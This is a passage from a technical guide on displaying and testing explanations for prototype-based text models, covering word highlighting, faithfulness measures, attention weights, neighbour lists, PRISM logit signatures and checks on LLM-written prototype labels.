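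Deleting "weakly acted" from a prototype's text always changes the text's embedding in the same way, but the effect on its similarity to the input depends on the input. The deletion probably lowers the similarity a lot for a review that complains about the cast, but it may change little for one that complains about the script, where deleting "poorly written" may matter more. The marks on a prototype therefore describe its comparison with one input, and reusing them for the next will mislead the reader.

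Marks on the input can mislead in a similar way. Fanconi and colleagues' test found one set of words to mark for the three prototypes that contributed most, not a set for each. Someone who sees those marks beside a single prototype will assume they explain that match. If the display presents prototypes one at a time, the builder should run the deletions separately for each.

Marks on the prototype's text also depend on projection. Without it, deleting words from the displayed text explains a similarity that the model never computed. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the marks would explain the similarity of 0.31, not the model's score of 0.82.

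### Testing marks on the input

Fanconi and colleagues tested their marks on film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes, using two common measures of faithfulness. Both start from the probability that the model gives its predicted class:

comprehensiveness = probability with the full text − probability without the marked words

sufficiency = probability with the full text − probability with only the marked words

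If the model gives Negative a probability of 0.90 for the full review, 0.40 without the marked words and 0.87 with only the marked words, comprehensiveness is 50 points and sufficiency is 3. High comprehensiveness means that the prediction depended on the marked words, and low sufficiency means that those words alone nearly reproduce it, so both are good results. Some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, so readers need to check the definition before comparing published scores.

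Fanconi and colleagues used a rationale-extracting network, in which one part selects words from the input and another classifies the text based on those words.

| | Prototype model | Rationale-extracting network |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness, points (higher is better) | 52.90 | 19.12 |
| Sufficiency, points (lower is better) | 2.63 | 5.81 |
| Accuracy, per cent | 82.65 | 73.84 |

The marked words clearly matter to this model's predictions. The 95 per cent confidence intervals do not overlap on either measure of faithfulness. A comprehensiveness of 52.90 means that, without the marked words, the average probability of the predicted class was at most 47.1 per cent, which is below even odds with two classes.

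The comparison with the other network is less conclusive. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show that the best possible score differs between models. They used versions of the two measures that remove words one at a time and average the results. On one dataset, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. In their example of two simple formulas whose correct explanations are known exactly, the correct explanation scores 0.75 for comprehensiveness when the formula spreads its weight over four features and 0.90 when it relies mainly on one. The rationale-extracting network's 19.12 might therefore be close to the best it could achieve. Edin and colleagues correct for these differences between models by searching for each model's best and worst possible scores on a text and rescaling the actual score between them.

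*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) had already warned against careless comparisons between models. It also found that both measures could keep fluctuating during training after accuracy had settled, so even two saved versions of one model may score differently.

Fanconi and colleagues' method has a further advantage in this test because it chooses words by deleting them, which is also how the test scores the choice. They also don't report how many words each method marked, although marking more words usually makes both scores look better. A fairer comparison would apply several marking methods to the same model, with the same number of marks, and include randomly chosen words. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, report such a comparison on another set of film reviews, marking a tenth of the words each time.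 Comprehensiveness was 0.01 for random words, 0.18 for attention weights and 0.38 for LIME, which estimates each word's importance by removing words in many combinations.

These measures also treat every marked word alike, so they are a poor fit for graded highlighting. *Noiser* (2025) uses "soft" versions that randomly blank out part of each token's vector, and the token's importance score determines how much is blanked out. A builder who displays five shades can use the soft versions to test the shades as well as the choice of words.

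Fanconi and colleagues tested only the marks on the input, so the figure of 52.90 doesn't measure whether the right words are coloured in the prototype's text. A builder with a projected model can test the marks on that text by removing the marked words, encoding what remains, and temporarily using the result as the prototype vector. If the prototype's contribution falls from 1.45 to 0.60 when the marked words are removed, but only to 1.35 when the same number of random words are removed, the marked words matter to the match.

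### Word combinations and broken sentences

Deleting one word at a time works badly when words act together. Take "the food was not good" and a prototype for complaints, with these invented similarities:

| Text | Similarity to the complaint prototype |
|---|---|
| the food was not good | 0.80 |
| the food was good | 0.35 |
| the food was not | 0.70 |
| the food was | 0.45 |

The search deletes "not" first because that lowers the similarity by 0.45. Deleting "good" afterwards raises the similarity, so "good" gets no mark. The reader sees only "not" marked, although the complaint depends on both words.

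Two words with the same meaning cause the opposite problem. In "a dull and boring film", deleting "dull" might lower the similarity by only 0.02 because "boring" still expresses the complaint. Deleting "boring" next might lower it by another 0.30. The rule that picks the fewest words would then mark only "boring", though it could have marked only "dull" if the search had deleted the words in the other order.

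Edin and colleagues reproduce both situations with formulas that combine features by AND or OR, and find that the choice between the two changes the best possible scores. A builder can look for combinations by deleting words in pairs, but a 25-word sentence has 300 pairs. Marking whole phrases takes less computation and keeps "not" together with "good".

Marks also do not show whether word order mattered. In "the room was awful until we complained, then it was great", a display might mark "awful" and "great". The reader can see which came first but not whether the model used the order. The builder can test this by swapping the two words, encoding the sentence again and comparing the similarities.

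Deletion also produces texts that nobody would write. After eight deletions, the review about the waiter might read "the and the an", and the encoder may place such a fragment almost anywhere. Some of the drop in similarity and the comprehensiveness score may therefore come from damage to the sentence rather than the loss of particular words.

Hsia and colleagues show how much scores can depend on how a model handles such fragments. They trained a detector to tell whole reviews from the marked words alone and from the leftover words. For whole reviews, the combined system used the original model, so its predictions and marks stayed the same. For leftover words, it set the probability of the predicted class to zero. Comprehensiveness for attention-based marks rose from 0.18 to 0.89, and even randomly chosen words reached 0.65. Fanconi and colleagues did not manipulate their scores this way,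 but a high score reflects only how a model handles fragments, and a seller could deliberately inflate it.

Hsia and colleagues discuss one proposed remedy, which is to train the model on texts with random words hidden so that the fragments resemble its training data. Fanconi and colleagues keep their encoder fixed, so this training would adjust only the layers after it. Comparing each score with the score for random deletions is simpler and requires no retraining.

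### Weights computed inside the model

Some models produce a number for every token as part of the prediction, so highlighting needs no extra encodings. Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023), in *Proto-lm*, add a layer of token-level attention between the encoder and the prototypes. If *h*ₜ is the contextual embedding of token *t*, the layer computes:

scoreₜ = *w* · tanh(*Ah*ₜ + *b*)

αₜ = exp(scoreₜ) / Σ exp(score), summed over all tokens

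embedding of the text = Σₜ αₜ *h*ₜ

The model learns *w*, *A* and *b*, and tanh maps each number to between −1 and 1. The second line is a softmax, so the weights add to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The text's embedding is then a weighted average of its token embeddings, and the display shades tokens with larger weights darker.

None of these formulas refers to a prototype, so a text has the same shading whichever prototype the model compares it with, and a prototype's displayed text has the same shading for every input. Builders can compute the shading once and store it. But unlike Fanconi and colleagues' marks, the shading cannot show which words made a particular input resemble a particular prototype.

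*This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPatient, a model for clinical notes that gives each of 1,266 diagnoses its own attention vector, *w*꜀, and its own prototype. The weight of token *t* for diagnosis *c* is the softmax of *w*꜀ · *h*ₜ, where *h*ₜ is the token's embedding. The same note can therefore have one set of highlights for sepsis and another for pneumonia. The model averages the token embeddings with these weights and measures the distance from the result to the diagnosis's prototype.

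The display puts highlighted phrases from the new patient's note beside phrases from an earlier patient's note. In one example, the new patient is a pedestrian hit by a cyclist, and the note includes "loss of consciousness for 6 minutes" and "coma score 9". The earlier patient, who had a cerebral haemorrhage, also lost consciousness and had a "gcs of 10" (Glasgow Coma Scale). A doctor will pair the two coma scores, but the model compares the notes using only one vector for each.

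Because the weights add up to 1, some token has the largest weight even when a note contains nothing relevant. Van Aken and colleagues found that the less relevant highlights often included stop words or punctuation, mainly for very common conditions such as hypertension. Doctors often don't mention these conditions in the note or record them as diagnoses, so the model has no clear pattern to learn. If the display uses the darkest shade for the largest weight in every note, nearly even weights look the same as a strong preference. One fixed scale for all notes of similar length would avoid this.

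A marked word can also be ambiguous. One of the words that ProtoPatient weights most heavily for sepsis is "SBP", which can mean systolic blood pressure or spontaneous bacterial peritonitis, an abdominal infection. The contextual embedding may distinguish the two, but the reader cannot tell from the highlight which meaning the model used.

Two doctors judged the highlights for 203 diagnoses in 20 patient letters and found them mostly relevant for 150. The highlights were mostly relevant for 89 per cent of the diagnoses the model predicted correctly and for 70 per cent of those it predicted wrongly. The doctors were judging plausibility, and a doctor who trusts a prediction because its highlights look sensible will often trust a wrong one.

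Van Aken and colleagues also tested faithfulness by hiding the most heavily weighted tenth of the tokens, then the next tenth, and so on, and measuring how quickly performance fell. It fell fastest for ProtoPatient on all three diagnoses tested, which they take as proof that its highlights are more faithful than those of four rival methods. But they ran the rival methods on a different model, PubMedBERT, so the faster drop may only mean that ProtoPatient is more sensitive to missing words. Ruling this out would require running the rival methods on ProtoPatient itself.

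Xie and colleagues calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency for proto-lm by removing prototypes instead of words, so their scores provide no evidence about the shaded words.

### The dispute over attention

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a prediction. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could give the same prediction, so the weights shown to users need not be the ones that mattered. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) also recounts a study by Serrano and Smith, in which removing words with high attention often changed little, while removing words with low attention sometimes ruined the prediction.

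Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts this defence for a model that predicts which laws apply to a case, but also checks how predictions change when the most heavily weighted sentences are removed. This check is sensible because the defence establishes only that attention might explain a prediction, so each model still needs its own test.

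Recent experiments support testing each model separately. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased four language models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent. Two models showed no effect on their predictions, one showed early signs of harm, and one showed mixed effects that roughly cancelled out. However, Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase only for words five tokens back, while the tests that found no effect involved words 40 to 90 tokens back.

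A study of fake-voice detectors, *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026), found that the same attention mechanism was faithful in one setting but not in another. The correlation between attention and measured importance was 0.62 in the first setting and −0.28 in the second, where it was not significantly different from zero. The attention maps were stable in both settings, so stable maps are not necessarily faithful.

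These results transfer only partly to proto-lm and ProtoPatient. In both, the attention weights directly form the vector that the model compares with its prototypes, whereas a language model has many attention layers with further processing between them. Jain and Wallace's objection still applies, though. If "awful" and "terrible" have nearly the same contextual embedding in a review, swapping their weights from 0.5 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.5 hardly changes the average or the prediction, but it moves the darkest shade from "awful" to "terrible".

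A large weight also doesn't mean that a token brought the text closer to the prototype. In a model that uses cosine similarity, the contribution of each token can be separated exactly. If *s* is the text's embedding and *p* the prototype, then:

cosine = Σₜ αₜ (*h*ₜ · *p*) / (‖*s*‖ ‖*p*‖)

Suppose two tokens both have a weight of 0.4, but *h*ₜ · *p* is 0.9 for one and −0.2 for the other. Before division by the lengths, the first token adds 0.36 and the second subtracts 0.08. A display of attention weights would shade both the same. A builder can instead shade each token by its weight times *h*ₜ · *p*, with a second colour for negative values. The shading would then differ between prototypes, as Fanconi and colleagues' marks do, without any extra encodings.

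Even these products apply to contextual embeddings, so a marked comma may represent the sentence around it, as in Proto-Trex. Dangal and Shakya likewise conclude that function words and punctuation contribute through the information in their vectors, not through the attention they receive. Highlighted punctuation in a hospital note may therefore not always be a failure of the attention layer, although van Aken and colleagues interpret it as one.

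### Marking what the input and prototype share

The methods described so far mark each text separately. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2025), in *This part looks alike this*, mark only features that are important to both the input and its nearest prototype. They score each feature in both examples with SHAP, which divides responsibility for a prediction among the features. They then square the scores, divide each square by the total for its example, and multiply the two results for each feature. They mark the features whose product is above average.

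Their example concerns the quality of apples:

| Feature | Score in input | Score in prototype | Product, calculated from their formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripeness | 3.65 | 3.16 | 0.234 |
| Sweetness | −1.72 | −3.07 | 0.049 |
| Size | −2.77 | −0.97 | 0.013 |
| Crunchiness | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The other three features have products close to zero. The average over all seven is 0.042, so the formula marks ripeness and sweetness. The published example also marks size, but its printed weight of 0.18 does not follow from the formula and the printed scores. Anyone who implements the method should follow the formula rather than try to reproduce the example.

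Squaring also removes the sign, so a feature that counts strongly for a class in the input and strongly against it in the prototype would still appear as shared. Requiring the two scores to have the same sign prevents this.

Karolczak and Stefanowski tested the method on six tabular datasets and wrote that it still needed testing on text. Their extended version, *Alike Parts* (2026), again uses six tabular datasets. They claimed in the earlier abstract that the method improves users' comprehension, but they didn't test this in either paper, and in the later one they left it to future user studies.

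In a table, every apple has a value for sweetness, so the method can multiply two apples' scores for that feature. Words in two reviews don't line up this way, and "rude waiter" in one may correspond to "unfriendly staff" in the other. A builder could score every pair of words across the two reviews by multiplying together their importance scores and the similarity of their embeddings, then mark the words in the highest-scoring pairs. This might show the reader which phrases correspond, but the marking method would produce those matches, since the prototype model compares only whole vectors.

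Karolczak and Stefanowski also advise against removing the unmarked features, because the model may then assign the prototype to a different class. Likewise, a text display that fades the unmarked words should keep them legible, because the model's similarity score depends on them too.

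## Showing a group of examples, a written label or the words a prototype predicts

A trained prototype usually responds to many texts, so marking words in one training text shows the reader only one example. A display can instead treat the prototype as the centre of a group and list several members, give statistics about them or name what they share. For a language model, it can also list the words that the prototype makes more likely.

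### Lists of neighbours

Das and colleagues build PROTOTEX's lists after training by measuring the distance from each prototype to every training example and sorting the examples, nearest first. For each new input, the display shows the top examples from the lists of the prototypes that most influenced the prediction.

An invented list shows what the extra examples add. Suppose a prototype's four nearest reviews are:

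1. "we waited forty minutes and the waiter just shrugged"
2. "asked for water and got an eye-roll"
3. "the host ignored us to finish a phone call"
4. "I sent the steak back and the manager argued with me"

Someone who saw only the first review would probably think the prototype was about waiting. The second and fourth don't mention a wait, but all four describe staff who treat customers with contempt. A reader who sees all four can correct the first guess but still has to find the common feature, and several may fit. For example, all four reviews are also complaints, and all describe restaurants with table service.

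Adding texts that the prototype does *not* respond to would narrow the possible explanations. Waiting is a poor explanation if "forty minutes for a table, but the staff kept apologising" has a low similarity score, and table service is irrelevant if "the shop assistant laughed at my question" has a high score.

The nearest examples are also the most typical ones, so a ranked list makes a group look more uniform than it is. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, where they clustered millions of short topic tags that a language model had written for passages of text. The same model then rated the coherence of tags from each cluster's centre, tags chosen at random and tags from its edge, on a scale of 1 to 10. They kept a cluster only if the ratings reached 9, 8 and 7 respectively, and about 17,000 of 80,000 clusters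 failed. A builder can sample a prototype's neighbours in the same way, using the texts that are closer to it than to any other prototype. A reader would learn more from three central examples, three random ones and three from the edge than from the nine nearest.

Lists of examples help readers compare prototypes only if the lists differ. The lists overlap little in the version of PROTOTEX with normalised distances, where almost every listed sentence is near only one prototype.

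A list of examples can also combine several prototypes without the reader noticing. In their user study, Das and colleagues showed five training sentences with each input, and each sentence stood for a different prototype. The model had no reason to contain a feature that all five shared, so participants who looked for one could be misled. Their published example may have the same problem. Its input describes a "feeding frenzy" around a scandal, and the three sentences shown as similar call an investigation a witch hunt, cast doubt on the FBI and mention a "Muslim spy ring". Grouping the sentences by prototype would avoid this confusion.

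PROTOTEX's hardest prototype to show is the one for sentences without propaganda. Das and colleagues gave this class a single prototype because its members have nothing in common except the absence of propaganda. The class makes up nearly two thirds of the sentences in their data, and in validation its sentences were associated only with that prototype. Five neighbours would be unrelated news sentences, and a reader who looked for a shared topic might well find a false one. A plain caption, such as "news sentences without propaganda", is more helpful here than any list of examples.

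### Statistics about the group

Counting features over hundreds of texts avoids the guesswork. *MD-ProTector* detects machine-written text using eight prototypes for machine text (M0 to M7) and eight for human text (H0 to H7). To describe the prototypes, the researchers took 7,200 test texts, half of them machine-written, and assigned each to the most similar prototype of its true class. They then measured 21 features of every text, such as length, use of the first person and whether it contained quotations, and compared the groups.

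The texts came from ten sources, including Yelp reviews and scientific writing, so in the first results a group could have a high rate of some feature simply because of the sources its texts came from. The researchers therefore also compared each group with other texts of the same class *from the same source*, using only sources with at least 20 texts in the group and 20 in the comparison set. The table gives some of the results.

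| Prototype | Texts | Published description | Difference within the same sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 424 | Quotation in 77.6%, instructions in 78.1% | Quotation 44.6 points more common |
| M7 | 311 | Academic expressions in 49.2% | 18.2 points more common |
| H7 | 442 | First person in 83.7% | 0.6 points less common |
| H5 | 1,370 | Template markers in 15.0% | No fair comparison, since all come from one source |
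| M2 | 541 | None | Share of repeated words 39 points higher |

The description of H7 is accurate but misleading. Most texts near H7 use the first person, but so do other human texts from the same sources, so first-person use cannot explain why these texts are near H7 rather than another human prototype. Of the 11 published prototype descriptions, six held up when texts were compared within the same source. Three pointed in the same direction but were not statistically significant, and the descriptions of H5 and H7 reflected only which sources their texts came from.

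Five prototypes have no published description. Together they cover about a quarter of the test texts and 43 per cent of the machine texts, so a user of this display would often see a blank. The texts of all of them except H2 differ significantly from other texts in the same sources. For example, M2's texts repeat words far more than other machine texts do, and M0's have a much more varied vocabulary. A builder could fill most of the blanks by choosing each description from this comparison within sources.

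To test whether the descriptions were stable, the researchers randomly split the texts in half 50 times and, in each half, calculated how strongly each prototype was associated with each of the 21 features. The average cosine between the two halves' results was 0.837 for machine prototypes and 0.908 for human ones, which is good evidence that the descriptions don't depend on a few odd texts. But each half had the same mix of sources, so a description that came only from the sources, like H7's, would also appear stable.

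In another test from the same paper, the researchers predicted each feature of a text from its source, then added the text's prototype to see how much the prediction improved. Adding the prototype reduced the error on new texts by 20.2 per cent for machine texts but by only 5.9 per cent for human texts. The human descriptions are therefore more stable but less informative, probably because many human groups come almost entirely from one source. For example, 97.9 per cent of H2's texts are from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. A caption naming the source would describe such a group better than any figure about its style.

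These summaries also leave out the detector's mistakes. Each text was assigned to a prototype of its true class, so the group for M5 contains only machine texts. If the detector wrongly flags a human restaurant review because it resembles M5, a reader who looks up M5 will find no human reviews there and may trust the prediction more than they should. A second summary of all the texts for which M5 determined the prediction would show how often the detector makes this mistake.

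### The words a prototype makes more likely

In a language model that predicts the next token, a prototype can be described by its effect on the output. PRISM, the architecture that Ley and colleagues developed, calculates this effect as part of each prediction. It starts from *z*, the vector that the network has computed from the text so far:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between *z* and every prototype. Set negative values to zero and keep only the largest few. These are the activations, *a*ᵢ.
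2. Multiply each active prototype *p*ᵢ by its activation and add the results. The sum, Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ, is an approximation of *z*.
3. Subtract the approximation from *z*. What remains is the residual, *r*.
4. Multiply by *W*, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get every token's score, or logit.

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding, so the scores separate exactly:

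ℓ = *Wr* + Σ *a*ᵢ*Wp*ᵢ

The product *Wp*ᵢ is the prototype's logit signature. It is fixed, so only the activation depends on the input. A display usually shows the five or ten tokens with the highest scores. For one prototype in the largest model (1.6 billion parameters), these are "dollars", "euros", "dollar", "Euros" and "USD".

Ley and colleagues get the signatures from *W* because storing them separately would take too much space. With 16,384 prototypes and a vocabulary of 50,259 tokens, a separate table would hold about 823 million numbers, roughly half as many as the whole model. The prototype vectors add only 26 million.

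The following made-up example has two active prototypes and two candidate tokens.

| Part of the score | "dollars" | "euros" |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| First prototype, activation 0.8 | 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Second prototype, activation 0.5 | 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.3 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Total | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Activations are never negative, but a signature can contain negative numbers, so the second prototype lowers the score for "dollars". A display of top tokens leaves this out because it shows only the tokens each prototype promotes most.

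### What a large residual means

In the example, the prototypes favour "dollars" by 1.3 to 0.5, but the residual makes the model rank "euros" higher. A reader who saw only the two prototypes would have a clear explanation for "dollars" instead of "euros".

The residual's score for one token means little by itself, because adding 5 to every token's score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between tokens matter. Here the residual scores "euros" 1.1 higher than "dollars", while the prototypes score "dollars" 0.8 higher. Printing these two differences for the leading candidates would let a reader see whether the prototypes account for the model's choice.

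The equation holds exactly for any set of prototypes, even random vectors, because the residual is defined as whatever the prototypes leave over. An exact breakdown therefore doesn't show that the prototypes explain much. PRISM's training objective penalises large residuals, and in a small model trained on children's stories, removing the residual raised the prediction error far less than removing the prototypes did. The increase from removing the residual was 0.95 when 8 prototypes could be active at once and 0.20 when 64 could.

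Short lists are also easier to understand, so builders face a difficult trade-off. In one example, the small model continued a story about a dragon. With up to 16 active prototypes, the one that contributed most had a vague signature beginning "story", "bird", "and", "new". With up to 8, the top prototype's signature began "dragon", "knight", "king". Allowing fewer prototypes made each one more specific but left more of the prediction to a part that nobody can read.

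The residual also matters more when prototypes are added to a model that has already been trained. When Ley and colleagues added them to an ordinary language model trained on the same stories, the prototypes supplied 60 to 72 per cent of the positive support for the correct token, compared with 94 per cent in a model trained with prototypes from the start.

A display should give the residual its own line. According to the caption of Ley and colleagues' diagram of a single prediction, the "Other" column combines the residual with 12 more active prototypes, though the accompanying text describes the residual as separate. If the two share a column, a reader can't tell whether a large number there comes from prototypes they could inspect or from the residual, which they can't.

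### Why PRISM doesn't project its prototypes

Ley and colleagues decided against projection, which would make each prototype identical to the vector at one position in the training text. They argue that a position in a text has only one observed next token, while a prototype stands for a range of possible continuations.

One of their prototypes completes place names that begin with "San". Its top tokens are "Francisco", "Diego", "Antonio", "Jose" and "Bernardino", and one training context displayed for it is "The Riverwalk in San", which was presumably followed by "Antonio". Projecting the prototype onto that position would probably raise "Antonio" and lower "Francisco", so the prototype would no longer represent these place names in general.

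This is a good reason to expect projection to do harm, but it doesn't show that projection is impossible. The vector at "The Riverwalk in San" also scores every token in the vocabulary, so a projected prototype would still have a full signature, though a narrower one. Ley and colleagues leave projection for future work, and how much it would reduce accuracy is unknown.

Without projection, each prototype differs from the contexts displayed for it. As in ProSeNet, two terms in the training objective keep this difference small, here by pulling prototypes and token positions towards each other. Ley and colleagues measured the remaining difference by searching a large set of validation text for the position most similar to each prototype. In their larger experiments, the average cosine similarity ranged from about 0.94 to 1.00.

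Even an average cosine of 0.94 between prototype and displayed context leaves some room for error. At that value, if a new position has a cosine of 0.9 with the displayed context, the formula given earlier for shortened texts puts its cosine with the prototype between 0.70 and 0.99, most likely near 0.85. Some prototypes may also be much farther from any text than the average, so a builder should print the cosine beside each context.

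The two training terms are well worth including. In the small model, leaving them out reduced the average cosine from 0.99 to 0.18, so the displayed contexts had little to do with the prototypes, but it barely changed the prediction error (1.24 instead of 1.25). When the model trained without the terms continued a story with the word "cake", the prototype that contributed most had the top tokens "tiger", "gorilla" and "child". With the terms included, the top tokens were "cake", "pastry" and "cakes".

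### Signatures and contexts answer different questions

A signature shows what a prototype promotes but not what activates it, so a token in it can be ambiguous without the activating contexts. For example, "bit" is near the top of two signatures that Ley and colleagues print, from different models. In the story model, the prototype responds to phrases such as "a little" and promotes "bit" as the next word. In the largest model, another prototype responds to "http://" and promotes "www", "youtu", "bit" and "goo", which begin web addresses.

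Contexts alone are ambiguous in the other direction. A fragment ending "For more information, please" shows when a prototype is active, but the reader has to guess whether it promotes "visit", "contact" or "see". (It promotes all three.)

Ley and colleagues therefore combine a name, some training contexts and the top tokens in what they call a prototype card. The contexts come from positions where the prototype is highly active. They show what the prototype resembles, but they don't establish that those texts caused the prediction. Ley and colleagues point out that what would change if a text were removed and the model retrained is a different question.

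PRISM's prototypes sit at the model's last step, after the network has computed *z*. A card can therefore show that the currency prototype was active, but not how the earlier layers detected that the text was about money. Ley and colleagues suggest adding prototypes to those layers in future work.

### Names written by a language model

Ley and colleagues had 16,384 prototypes, too many to name by hand, so they gave Claude Sonnet 4 each prototype's top tokens and summaries of its nearest contexts, and asked for a short name and a description. In a second pass, Claude sorted the prototypes into broad categories. Ley and colleagues describe the results only as lightweight summaries for navigating the prototypes.

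Some of the names leave out important information. One prototype is called "psychological concepts", which is a fair description of its top tokens ("purpose", "belonging", "ownership", "identity" and "achievement"). But both contexts shown for it end in "a sense of", and one is about an arts organisation. A reader who knew only the name would expect the prototype to be active in articles about psychology. A name such as "what follows 'a sense of'" would be a better guide.

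A name can also omit exceptions. The top tokens of the prototype named "Physics and Chemistry" are "physics" with a score of 3.35, "chemistry" with 3.29 and "economics" with 2.85. The third score is close to the others, which suggests that the prototype promotes academic subjects more generally. Readers who saw only the name could not notice this. The summaries that Gemini wrote for ProtoSiTex could omit similar exceptions.

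The published cards don't show how common these problems are. For their main gallery, Ley and colleagues chose one card from each broad family and favoured those whose tokens and contexts visibly agreed. They don't report any test of the names.

The researchers tested whether signatures can identify the prototypes behind a type of output. They searched the signatures for sexual keywords and flagged 86 prototypes. While the model generated text, they subtracted five times the flagged prototypes' contributions from the token scores. Another language model rated the results, and the average rating for sexual content fell from 0.668 to 0.154 on a scale from 0 to 2. Writing quality hardly changed. The signatures had therefore identified prototypes that contributed to the sexual content.

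Ley and colleagues acknowledge that the search also caught prototypes for general language about gender. One of the flagged prototypes promotes "woman", "girl" and "transgender" as well as "sex". A builder who suppressed it in a product could make the model worse at discussing women's health, and would not see this from an average rating for sexual content.

### Themes in Prototype Transformer

The prototypes in *Prototype Transformer* (Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026) are further from training examples. Each layer of the language model has 32 prototypes, which replace the attention mechanism that normally passes information between tokens. Each prototype controls a channel that keeps a running average of the information written to it. A token writes most of its information to the channels whose prototypes it resembles, and later tokens read from those channels. The prototypes therefore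 direct information within the model and don't directly affect the score of any word.

Training includes no step that ties these prototypes to real texts, so Yordanov and colleagues interpret them afterwards. For each prototype, they rank texts from a validation set by how much they write to its channel. They pick out the tokens that write most in each of the top ten texts and give the result to GPT-5.1. The model names the main theme and rates, from 1 to 10, how distinct it is and how many of the ten texts contain it. It also counts the unrelated themes. The themes found include school stories, illnesses and place names.

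They compared the ratings with those for the attention heads of an ordinary LLaMA-type transformer and for the features that a sparse autoencoder found in it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to split a model's vectors into simpler parts.

| Method | How distinct (higher is better) | Coverage (higher is better) | Unrelated themes (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype Transformer | 6.52 | 7.88 | 3.86 |
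| LLaMA, best sparse autoencoder features | 5.91 | 7.86 | 4.33 |
| LLaMA, attention heads | 5.02 | 6.69 | 5.02 |
| Null baseline | 3.20 | 4.03 | 6.97 |

The prototypes do best in every column, but their lead over the autoencoder is small, and negligible in coverage. The last column matters more for designing a display. On average, GPT-5.1 found almost four unrelated themes in a prototype's ten strongest texts, so a label that names only one leaves out a good deal. Even for the baseline, GPT-5.1 gave the theme it named a coverage of 4 out of 10, so a language model asked to find a theme will usually find one.

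Better evidence comes from disabling prototypes. Yordanov and colleagues found that this changed the probability of the words the labels suggest, strongly for some prototypes and hardly at all for others. When they blocked the channel of a prototype they had identified as "female", the probability of "women" fell by 3.13 per cent on average and by 16.60 per cent in the most affected sentence. Disrupting a prototype they had identified as partly "male" raised the probability of "women" by up to 16.95 per cent, and disrupting a neutral one had almost no effect. The average fall was 9.96 per cent for "New Zealand" but only 0.73 per cent for "mental", as in mental health.

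The experiments don't show whether the "female" prototype is active only in texts about women. It could also be active in texts on several other themes and still affect "women" when blocked. Yordanov and colleagues say that some prototypes have several meanings and that readers should treat the labels as approximations.

### Testing a label on new texts

In both language models, the label came from the strongest examples, and GPT-5.1 rated its themes on the same texts it had used to name them. A label can fit those texts well and still be a poor guide to others. A direct test is to have someone predict, from the label alone, which new texts will activate the prototype:

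1. Collect texts that played no part in writing the label. Choose 50 that activate the prototype, including some that do so only moderately, and 50 at random from those that do not.
2. Show them in random order to a person or a language model, together with the label but without any scores, contexts or top tokens.
3. Ask which texts will activate the prototype.
4. Compare the answers with the model's actual activations.

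Suppose the label is "slow service", and the judge picks 36 of the 50 activating texts and 4 of the 50 others. That is a hit rate of 72 per cent and a false alarm rate of 8 per cent. If most of the 14 missed texts complain about rude staff, the label is too narrow, and "poor service" may do better. The builder should test the new label on fresh texts, since it was written to fit the old ones.

The equal numbers of texts make this label look better than it would in use. In PRISM's largest model, at most 32 of the 16,384 prototypes are active at any position, so an average prototype is active at no more than one position in 512. It would be active at about 100 of 51,200 positions. A label with the same rates would match 72 of those and 4,088 of the other 51,100, so the prototype would be active at fewer than 2 per cent of the positions the label matched. A builder has to report how often the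 prototype is active along with the two rates.

Random texts are also easy to reject, so the test needs some harder ones, ideally texts that activate a neighbouring prototype. The label "restaurant complaint" might pass a test that uses only random texts for a dozen prototypes, because any complaint looks unlike a random text. If the label can't separate the texts of one complaint prototype from those of another, it doesn't explain to the reader why the model chose one of them.

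Results from Madsen and colleagues suggest that labels will do worse on new texts. A language model rated how relevant their named concepts were to passages, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.50 for passages whose own tags had led to the concept, and 2.94 when a trained annotator model assigned concepts to passages it had not seen in training. Some of the drop must come from the annotator's mistakes rather than the names. A prototype builder can avoid this complication, because the model's activations show exactly which texts the label should apply to.

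For a language model, the builder should test the two halves of a card separately. One judge uses the label to predict where the prototype will be active, and another uses it to predict which tokens the prototype will promote. The label "Psychological concepts" would probably fail the first test and do reasonably well on the second. A label with two parts, such as "after 'a sense of': purpose, belonging, identity", has a fair chance of passing both.

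## Choosing which prototypes to list and which numbers to print

A display can mislead by listing the wrong prototypes, even if it shows a suitable text for each one. The number of prototypes ranges from ten in Proto-Trex to more than a thousand in some versions of proto-lm, so the builder usually has to pick a few to show. The prototypes most similar to the input, though the obvious ones to list, may not be the ones that most affected the prediction.

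### Similarity or contribution

Friedrich and colleagues print both numbers for the input "I really like the good food and kind service here". Their table lists the four prototypes that contributed most but orders them by similarity.

| Prototype | Start of displayed text | Similarity score | Class weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P6 | I found this place very inviting | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
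| P4 | Incredibly delicious!!! | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
| P2 | This place is really high quality | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |
| P8 | Oliver Rocks! | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |

P8 is the least similar of the four prototypes but supplies nearly half of their combined contribution of 8.77, because its class weight is more than twice that of any of the others.

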